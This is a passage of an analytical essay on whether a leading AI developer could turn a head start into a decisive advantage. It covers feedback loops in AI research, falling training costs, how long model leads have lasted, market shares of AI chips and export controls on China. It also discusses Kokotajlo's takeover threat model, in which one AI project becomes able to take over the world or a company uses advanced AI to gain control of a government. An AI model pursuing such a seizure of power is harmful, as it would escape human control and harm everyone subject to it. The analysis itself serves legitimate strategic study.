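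Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Let *T* be the computing power available for training, and suppose that software efficiency helps only until it equals *T*. Capability then can't exceed *T*². If A has 20 units and B has 10, A can reach 400 and B only 100, so twice the hardware allows four times the capability. They also suggest a reason to doubt that real progress has to work this way. Researchers may have focused on methods for large models because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might find methods that suit smaller models.

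### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and eight other economists estimated whether AI research could already accelerate without more chips or people. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Tripling software efficiency adds about seven points to the index. Software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so they take *r* as 1, meaning that tripling research inputs triples software efficiency. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, a seven-point gain would therefore have to triple research effort, an increase of roughly 15 percent per point.

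The best available figure for the actual effect is an estimate by Anthropic's own staff that the company's Claude models made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 points that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.8. The older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from using AI. The gain works out to about 9 percent per point. A gain of 15 percent per point would have required staff to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

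They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, surveyed technical workers, who reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even an accurate figure would overstate the effect on research as a whole, because people do only part of the work and faster staff still have to wait for experiments.

But the conclusion also depends on the estimate that software efficiency triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate of tenfold growth, which covers every stage of building a model. The table shows how strong the loop would be with each figure if research inputs still tripled every year and nothing else changed. It sustains itself at 1:

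| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Staff four times as productive | Staff twice as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10 times | 1.18 | 0.59 |

The loop has already crossed the threshold if the higher estimate of software progress and Anthropic's own productivity figure are both right. With more cautious productivity figures it hasn't, whichever estimate of software progress is right. Research inputs may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If so much extra effort didn't speed up progress, *r* would be lower than they assume.

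Chan and colleagues also judge that AI's contribution hasn't reached the threshold but is probably approaching it, though they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. The evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Whitfill is an author of the estimates of *r*, the study of experiments and the September calculation, and Davidson and Eth are among Chan's co-authors.

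### What the companies report

Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a few percent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. By another Anthropic measure, the share of research and development that its AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic reported both figures itself, and neither measures how much faster AI improves as a result. If AI did a quarter of the work at the same speed and quality as people, the company would save labour without making faster progress.

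Spending by OpenAI's researchers has risen just as steeply. According to an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. This measures how much computing power the agents use, not what they achieve, but it suggests that researchers find them worth paying for.

Faster coding can move the bottleneck to another step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the constraint at Anthropic. If writing code took half the time and reviewing it took the other half, infinitely fast writing would only double the pace. Improving one part of an AI system has a similarly limited effect. If training consists of two steps that use equal computing power, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole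 process becomes only 1.8 times as efficient.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models efficiency and capability separately. Greater efficiency gives a company more AI researchers for the tasks that AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. When research requires many complementary tasks, having plenty of AI labour for some of them can't make up for having too few people for the rest. Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

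AI may also have started with the easiest improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low-hanging ones. If so, the early results would exaggerate what more AI of the same ability could achieve. A more capable AI could make harder improvements, so the early results don't show how far AI can speed up AI research.

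Even a strong feedback loop might improve only some abilities. Researchers can quickly check whether a program runs faster, but finding out whether a business plan works may take years. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI progress could accelerate in areas such as coding and mathematics without accelerating in the wider range of tasks that earn money. A company in that position would have better research software but not necessarily the revenue to buy more chips.

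### One company or the whole field

AI research can speed up for everyone without changing who is ahead. If A and B receive each improvement at the same time, both double their software efficiency, and A still has twice as many chips. The loop favours one company only if that company keeps its improvements to itself long enough to use them in finding the next ones. It can do this by using its best AI internally before selling it, and Chan and colleagues point out that outsiders might not notice how much research it had automated.

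Suppose two companies have the same number of chips and follow the same path, but one automates its research six months earlier. They don't learn from each other. The leader's advantage then develops as follows:

| | Ratio of software efficiency when the follower starts | Ratio when the leader reaches 512 times its starting level |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1.39 | 2.6 | 50 |
| *r* = 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| *r* = 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

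A six-month head start grows into an enormous advantage above the threshold and gradually loses its value below it. Even above the threshold, a technological limit would let the follower catch up, as in Davidson's argument about economies. If software couldn't improve beyond 512 times its starting level, the follower would reach that level six months after the leader.

More chips give a company an advantage in both cases. Suppose A has twice as many chips as B, both start at the same time, and experiments aren't a bottleneck. With Chan and colleagues' figures, A's software efficiency grows 2.6 times as fast as B's at first. It reaches 512 times its starting level in less than 7 months, while B's takes more than 17. If *r* is 0.75, A's software efficiency levels off at eight times B's. Combined with its twofold lead in hardware, this would give A 16 times as many AI researchers as B, without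 runaway acceleration.

So far, owning the most chips hasn't guaranteed a lead in software. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* points out that Google struggled to keep up with the leading AI companies despite investing heavily in its Gemini models. It adds that Elon Musk's xAI couldn't make use of its Colossus 1 data centre and was handing it over to Anthropic. A company that is ahead in software may therefore be able to make up for having fewer chips by using those of a company that is behind.

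In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that because AI can help to make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu). For software alone to produce that advantage, *r* would have to stay above 1, experiments could not become a severe bottleneck, and the leader would have to keep its methods from rivals throughout.

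## How rivals catch up

Premise 4 is that rivals cannot catch up by copying the leader or by finding cheaper methods. A leader may be able to guard its methods for a while, but it has little control over how quickly its older models become cheaper to match. The cost of training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93 percent accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021.

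Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such falls to cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Suppose a developer spends *i* dollars on training. The price of hardware determines how many operations the money buys, *fₕ*(*i*), and the algorithms determine how well a model trained with that many operations performs:

performance = *fₐ*(*fₕ*(*i*))

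Both functions rise over time, so a given level of performance gets cheaper and more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. The largest investors benefit from this too, so they can still reach each new capability first.

Suppose a large company spends $100 million on training each model, a smaller company $6.25 million and a research group $100,000. Everyone learns of each improvement at once, and the cost of any given performance falls fourfold every year. That is close to the rate in the earlier example of two developers who both started with $1,000. A capability that would cost $400 million at the start then spreads as follows:

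| Years | Cost of the capability | Who can afford it | What the large company's budget would have cost to match at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400 million | Nobody | $100 million |
| 1 | $100 million | Large company | $400 million |
| 3 | $6.25 million | Both companies | $6.4 billion |
| 6 | $98,000 | Everyone | $410 billion |

The smaller company is always two years behind, because its budget is one-sixteenth as large and costs take two years to fall sixteenfold. For those two years, only the large company has the capability, and it may have a monopoly. If costs fell tenfold a year, the lag would be about 14 months. Pilz and colleagues expect smaller companies to respond by specialising. In 2023, for example, several small language models outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4 in niches such as finance, though they were much weaker in general.

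In the example, budgets stay the same, but Pilz and colleagues report that the largest investors had been doubling their spending on training every two years. If the smaller company's budget didn't grow, each doubling would put it another six months behind.

### When better performance stops mattering

The smaller company can catch up completely if there is a ceiling on useful performance. Suppose customers gain nothing from performance beyond a level that would cost $6.4 billion to reach at the start. The large company reaches that level after three years, the smaller one after five and the research group after eight, and from then on all three have equally useful models.

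Some tasks already have such a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so there is little left to gain. In other cases the program can still improve, but its users wouldn't notice. A device that responds to a fixed list of spoken commands doesn't get more useful when it learns to recognise rare words.

Pilz and colleagues still expect winner-take-all results in some markets. A leader can keep its customers after rivals have matched its models, for instance by building the models into products people already use. Their example is Google, which was adding its chatbot to its search engine and office software. Early profits can also pay for economies of scale or for tactics that shut out smaller competitors. Where one side's gain is the other's loss, a tiny advantage may be enough to win. A trading program that is slightly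 faster than the others can take most of the profit from a brief difference in prices. In such markets, a ceiling on performance removes the leader's advantage only if it is exact, because any remaining difference decides who wins.

### Who gets the improvements

Developers don't all learn of improvements at once. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues say that unpublished methods spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs. If private methods cut the large company's training costs to a quarter of everyone else's, the smaller company in the example would be three years behind instead of two.

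But rivals don't have to train everything themselves. In July 2023, Meta released the parameters of its Llama 2 model. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. The research group in the example could therefore have the capability as soon as someone released a suitable model, instead of waiting six years. Developers also sell access to models they run on their own machines, which gives customers the capability but lets the developer charge for it, monitor its use and withdraw it.

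### How fast costs are falling

Estimates of how fast costs fall vary widely. Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold per year, so answers that cost $1,000 one year would cost $25 the next. For other scores and tests, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The fastest falls came in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI doubts whether they will persist.

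These are prices for using a model, and they matter most to customers. A rival that wants to build its own model needs the cost of training to fall. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used two estimates of yearly software progress, threefold and tenfold, which give a rough idea of the pace. At those rates, a $100 million training run would cost $33 million or $10 million a year later on the same hardware.

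The newest capabilities can become more expensive while old ones become cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Price of Progress* that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. A rival with a fixed budget may therefore easily afford last year's best performance but be further than ever from affording this year's.

### How long AI leads have lasted

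Since early 2024, no AI model has stayed at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index for long. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to take the lead from then through June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. It also counts a change when a company's new model beats its own earlier one, which happens often. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, but OpenAI as a company led for 194 days in a row. By Globaia's count, which uses the same index, the record has passed from one company to another 12 times since GPT-4.

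The lead was still changing hands in late 2026. On a different ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at the end of October, according to t3n's *Anthropic legt nach* (2026). Anthropic then retook it with Claude Fable 5.2, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The best model also depends on the task. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 percent on a programming benchmark, against 61.2 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, but 51.4 percent on one for business tasks, against Gemini's 53.9 percent.

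These companies are all among the largest in the field, so the changes at the top don't show that a small competitor can catch up. Better evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. In an earlier analysis, the average lag was three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

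The four-month figure depends on a lenient test. Epoch AI treats an open model as having caught up with a closed one unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model must score higher, the average lag is six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, which the leading models take a little over six months to gain at the recent pace of about 15 points a year. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 three days later.

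The same lag can also mean a larger gap in scores than it used to. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A four-month lag therefore used to mean a gap of less than 3 points and now means a gap of about 5.

The lag between countries has been somewhat longer. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 onwards, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. Every model that led the index in that period came from the United States.

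### What public releases leave out

Epoch AI can rank a model only if enough public test results exist for it, and leading companies don't always release their best models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a rival that is four months behind the public version is seven months behind the company.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had effects before its public release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Selected partners had already been using it to find and fix them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model came out. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI is finding vulnerabilities on a large scale.

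Open models may also look better than they are. They tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers put more effort into raising scores on public ones.

Even a released model isn't available to everyone in the same form. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but organisations have to apply to use Mythos for work in cybersecurity or biomedical research. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. In testing, it found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Companies may restrict such models to prevent misuse, but in doing so they also decide who can use the most powerful capabilities first.

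Rankings of models also leave out how many copies each side can run. Sytsma suggests that China's capacity to build infrastructure and deploy technology on a large scale could give it an advantage even without the best models.

High scores don't guarantee useful work either. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, not even the two that topped its index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). A lead of a few points on the index could therefore make little difference to what a company can earn.

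### Kokotajlo's argument

A lead of a few months might still be decisive if progress became fast enough. In his 2019 essay, republished by AI Impacts, Kokotajlo assumes that AI will transform the world gradually, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even then, he gives at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world.

He starts with military history, arguing that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. Steamships with iron hulls, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No state did conquer the world, because none was ever 30 years ahead of all the others. But if progress were 10 times faster, 3 years would bring as much change as 30 did then. At 100 times the speed, it would take less than four months, and leads of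 that length are common in technology.

Suppose a follower stays exactly four months behind, and that one can measure technology by how much an agent can do with a given set of chips. The leader's advantage then depends on how quickly technology doubles:

| Time for technology to double | Leader's advantage with a four-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times |
| 6 months | 1.59 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
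| 2 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |

Open models would be as close behind in the last row as in the first, but the gap would be far more dangerous. It might not be decisive, though, because a sixteenfold advantage in technology doesn't make up for having one-twentieth of the chips.

Supply problems also weaken the historical comparison. Kokotajlo suggests that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of defeating the whole world of 1910, but its army needed fuel, ores and spare parts, many of which the world of 1910 could not have supplied. A leader that depends on foreign suppliers has a similar weakness, even if its weapons are decades ahead.

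### A shrinking lead in time

Kokotajlo later decided that a different part of the argument was wrong. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose a follower discovers or learns 300 ideas a year and the leader is 100 ideas ahead. The follower needs four months to reach the leader's current position. If everyone's progress speeds up tenfold, the follower gains 3,000 ideas a year and needs only 12 days. To stay four months ahead, the leader would have to increase its stock of secret ideas from 100 to 1,000.

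If neither side shared anything, the leader would stay ahead by the same amount of time. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is always three seconds behind. But much of a project's progress comes from research that everyone can use, which he compares to a strong wind pushing both cars. If the wind provides 90 percent of the leader's acceleration, the distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks greatly.

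Suppose the follower now gains 3,000 ideas a year, and the leader gains those 3,000 plus 300 that it keeps secret. After a year, the leader is 400 ideas ahead instead of 100. But the follower now needs about seven weeks to reach the leader's current level, compared with four months at the beginning.

Kokotajlo's original argument requires a lead equal to 30 years of progress at the old pace, or 9,000 ideas. The leader gains only 300 ideas a year on the follower, so it would need about 30 years to get that far ahead. If it kept 3,000 extra ideas secret each year, it would need about three years. He concludes that the argument was wrong, because faster progress automatically makes it harder to stay several months or years ahead when most research is public.

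Kokotajlo still concludes that a decisive lead is possible. He thinks a single company would probably have enough of an advantage if it did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research when progress began to speed up. A commenter asked whether the ability to dominate depends on a lead in ideas rather than a lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that someone could probably build a better model based on ideas. In the example, the lead in ideas quadruples in the same year that the lead in time falls by more than half.

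### Leaks, sales and coalitions

The leader can stay ahead only if its ideas stay secret while they are still useful. Kokotajlo argues in the original essay that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research, because people and institutions would stay much the same. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, and still took four years longer to build its own. If technology doubled every month and a stolen design took six months to put to use, the leader would have advanced 64-fold by then.

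That comparison doesn't hold for every kind of theft. A spy who steals a finished model's parameters can use the model as soon as they have enough chips to run it. The follower's own AI could also help it copy other inventions faster, as Davidson argued about national economies. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is less useful here because it covers the larger side copying the smaller one, not the reverse.

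A company that keeps its inventions to itself also loses sales, and a rival that sells its own may earn more and overtake it. Kokotajlo replies that investors or a parent company could support a secretive project for about five years, citing the AI company DeepMind, which was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year at the time.

A company can also sell access to a model without revealing how it built the model. But if its customers include rival researchers, the model helps them too. In Kokotajlo's comparison, this strengthens the wind that pushes both cars. To avoid this, the company has to withhold its best AI from many of the customers who would pay most for it.

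Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. Kokotajlo thinks a single AI project would leak far less than a whole economy. Other countries could also unite against a secretive leader and share their research only with each other. A leader that got 90 percent of its ideas from public research would then progress much more slowly.

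Kokotajlo expects such coalitions to be difficult in AI because research depends on a few talented people who talk face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would be a single project that might gain a decisive advantage. This answers the claim that no one could ever dominate, but it doesn't help the first mover, because its opponents would be the ones in control.

The leader's size also matters. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano agreed that a major power, but not a smaller entity such as a company, could plausibly pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily. Kokotajlo answers that a company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could gain control of that government, for example by using advanced AI to lobby.

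### First movers in ordinary markets

In many industries, most pioneers have failed to turn an early start into a lasting lead. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories through historical records. Of the companies that were first to sell a product, 47 percent failed. Pioneers had an average market share of 10 percent and were still the market leader in only 11 percent of the categories.

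Earlier studies had made pioneers look much more successful, with average market shares of around 30 percent, but many of these studies relied on surveys of companies that still existed. If half of all pioneers fail and the other half each have 20 percent of their markets, a survey of the survivors gives an average of 20 percent, though the average for all pioneers is 10 percent. People at surviving companies may also wrongly remember their company as the pioneer.

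Golder and Tellis found that the companies that led a market early in its growth entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, yet had almost three times the pioneer's market share on average. But they selected these companies because they had already become leaders, so their later success doesn't prove that entering late is a good strategy.

This evidence counts strongly against the idea that whoever tries first will win, but less strongly against the first-mover argument, in which the first mover is the first to hold a large enough stake. Such a first mover resembles the early market leaders more than the pioneers. But even the early market leaders had an average share of less than 30 percent, which left most of the market to others.

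A company that enters a market 13 years late can succeed if the product changes slowly, but a follower in AI might have only months if research became much faster. An AI system may also help to build its successor, which a product like disposable nappies can't do. The business record is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if that feedback became strong enough to sustain itself.

Lieberman and Montgomery's 1988 article lists the advantages of late entry and also explains how being first can help. A pioneer may stay ahead in technology, gain customers who find it hard to switch, or claim scarce assets before rivals do. In AI, cheaper methods and imitation mostly erode a lead in technology and do less to erode an advantage in scarce assets such as chips.

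## Who controls the supply of computing power, and whether rivals can be shut out

A rival that has copied all the leader's methods still needs chips to run them on. Under Premise 5, once the leader's stake is large enough, it can keep rivals out, for instance by stopping them from getting enough chips. Whether anyone is close to that point depends on whether a stake means owning chips, renting them, or controlling how many exist, since different organisations do each.

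### Shares of the world's AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world's total, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Ben's Bites' *Google controls ~25% of global AI compute*. It was the largest owner because it designs its own chips, called TPUs, and also buys Nvidia's.

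Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, counting the chips China makes itself.

| Holder | Share of AI computing power | Compared with everyone else together |
|---|---|---|
| Five largest owners together | 71% | 2.4 times |
| Google | about 25% | 0.33 times |
| OpenAI, almost all rented | roughly 10% | 0.11 times |
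| United States | 72% | 2.6 times |
| China | about 10% | 0.11 times |

No company owns even a third of the computing power, the lowest of the thresholds for a decisive stake. The five largest owners together have well over half, but they compete with one another. The United States has more than half, and about seven times as much as China, though that lead falls short of the "orders of magnitude" that Takahashi requires. The US government can pass laws that bind the companies that own the chips, though it doesn't own the chips itself.

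All these shares are estimates. Epoch AI's ownership data leave out some owners and compare chips by peak speed at one kind of arithmetic, which can differ from how useful the chips are in practice. The country figures rely on customs records, which smugglers try to evade.

### Owning, renting and manufacturing

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each developer was using in December 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100 chip (H100-equivalents). The central estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been using more.

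Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world total at around 20 million in May 2026. OpenAI's December figure is about 9 percent of that. Its share in December was slightly higher because the world total was smaller then.

A company can therefore reach the top of the field without owning chips, which makes an early stock of them less decisive. But a company that rents chips depends on their owner. SpaceXAI rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, which compete with it in AI, and it could refuse to renew their contracts. It would then lose the rent, and they could turn to another supplier. Refusing to rent to a company would shut it out only if all the main owners did so.

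Manufacturers have a different kind of control because they decide who gets new chips. According to Epoch AI, the world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, chips less than a year old provide 62 percent of the total, so whoever allocates this year's production largely determines how computing power is divided next year.

Very few companies control the supply of computing power. Nvidia designs the chips that provide as much as two-thirds of installed computing power, according to Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026). The Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate computer memory production. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists ASML as the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon.

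### Barriers to entry

A newcomer needs an enormous amount of money. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre in mid-2026 had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, drew about 1.1 gigawatts of electricity and had cost $35 billion. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and several companies have held it. The Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that the five largest owners planned to spend almost $700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, most of it for AI.

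Capital is the barrier that most clearly favours the largest buyers, but it is constraining even them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that their combined spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings.

However, companies with enough money can't always get the chips they want. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce. Customers have booked its most advanced production lines through 2028, along with all of a planned Arizona factory before construction had started. TSMC reportedly refused requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. Google, the largest owner of computing power, reportedly couldn't meet its 2026 production targets because it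 hadn't secured enough capacity, and analysts cut their forecast for its output from four million chips to three million.

Memory is also scarce. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips so that data can reach the processor quickly. Each gigabyte takes three to four times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. The manufacturers cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money, and some memory prices rose by over 600 percent in 2025. The head of SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030.

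Electricity was the most common constraint on computing power in 2024 and 2025, but CNAS expects chip production to be the tighter constraint through at least the end of 2026. Which constraint is tighter can change again, and it varies between companies. In late 2025, Microsoft still named energy as its main concern.

These shortages limit everyone's growth, but they hurt some buyers more than others. AI companies got more chips partly by outbidding smartphone makers, and analysts expect the smartphone market to shrink by 13 percent in 2026. Companies that bought H100s early also have an advantage, because newcomers must now pay more to rent one than they would have several years ago.

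How manufacturers ration their output matters as much as how scarce it is. If they sell to the highest bidder, the richest company can increase its share. If they give each customer the same percentage increase on last year's order, shares stay the same. TSMC has done some of both. It has reserved capacity for reliable long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, because it fears that demand for AI might collapse.

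### Why a stake must be renewed

Epoch AI finds that the amount of AI computing power added each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. The world total doubles at about the same pace, so a company that owned half of it and stopped buying would own about a quarter after nine months and an eighth after 18 months.

Chips also wear out or become too expensive to run. Suppose they last five years. While the total is growing 2.6-fold a year, retirements barely matter, because chips more than five years old would provide less than 1 percent of it. If growth stopped, retirements would be the only thing eroding the company's share. The table compares the two cases, assuming in the second that the company's chips are evenly spread in age and that its rivals buy all the replacements:

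| Years without buying | Share if the total doubles every nine months | Share if the total stays constant and chips last five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 42.5% |
| 1.5 | 12.5% | 35% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0% |

Five years is only an illustration, since a chip's useful life depends on what could replace it. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation, so the owner of a data centre with a fixed electricity supply could gain a lot by replacing chips that still work. In a shortage, however, owners keep old chips longer. Meta has said it will run some older data centres for longer than planned because it can't get new servers fast enough.

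To keep its half of the total, the company has to buy half of all new computing power. If the total grows from 100 units to 260 in a year, the company must go from 50 to 130, which means buying 80 units, or 1.6 times what it already has. It then has to do the same the following year from a larger base. Epoch AI expects that OpenAI and Anthropic may rapidly increase their shares over the next few years, but that continued growth after that would require AI to transform the economy. This is the hardware loop of Sytsma's model from the leader's side, since the leader's income has to keep pace with a growing chip bill.

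By the same arithmetic, a leader can sharply reduce a rival's share of the world's computing power just by keeping it from buying new chips. A country that starts with 30 percent and can't get any new chips has 11.5 percent after a year and 4.4 percent after two.

### Buying up the supply

A company could try to shut out rivals by buying all of Nvidia's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million of them in 2026. At roughly $40,000 each, the price Epoch uses for Nvidia's B300, they would cost about $236 billion, not counting buildings or electricity. The five largest owners of computing power are spending an average of about $140 billion each on everything, including chips. Other buyers would also bid up the price, and Google and Amazon would still have chips of their own design.

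Suppliers also have reasons to refuse to sell to only one buyer. A manufacturer with a single customer would have to accept that customer's terms and would be ruined if the orders stopped. Nvidia does not currently depend on a single buyer, since its four or five largest customers together provide about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI.

Long-term contracts exclude rivals less completely. CNAS notes that manufacturers have often committed their capacity so far ahead that no more is available at any price. A latecomer then has to wait until the contracts expire or new factories open, but it can sign contracts for the new factories before they open.

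Competition authorities can strike down exclusive contracts or block the purchase of a key supplier, but they act slowly. If a case takes three years while total computing power doubles every nine months, the total grows 16-fold before the judgment, and a rival that couldn't buy chips in the meantime would have a sixteenth of its original share. An authority could avoid this by suspending the contract during the case. Antitrust law also offers no protection against a government that wants to exclude foreign rivals.

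### Export controls on China

The United States' restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, in place since 2022, are the best test so far of whether a leader can shut out a rival. China can get around them by making its own chips, smuggling foreign ones or renting them in other countries.

Chinese production is still far behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million in 2026. That is 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. American controls also keep the best lithography machines out of China, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese replacements are unlikely before 2030. As a result, TSMC can fit about twice as many transistors into the same area as China's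 leading chip factory.

The controls also make computing power more expensive. At an assumed price of $20,000, a Huawei chip delivers less than a third as much arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's B300. But the two may offer the same value for tasks limited by how fast data moves in and out of memory.

Smuggling has made up part of the shortfall. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Trade records contain some evidence of a route through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

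These figures don't cover renting computing power, which seemed to be legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese companies.

An American rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security in the US Commerce Department (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about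 750 H100s, less than a two-thousandth of what OpenAI was using a year earlier. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), data centres that share work count together towards the limit, and chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes.

American policy has been much less consistent than this suggests. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a chip two generations behind its best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, including a 25 percent tariff and a cap on sales to China at half the quantity shipped to American customers. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October 2026. In November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

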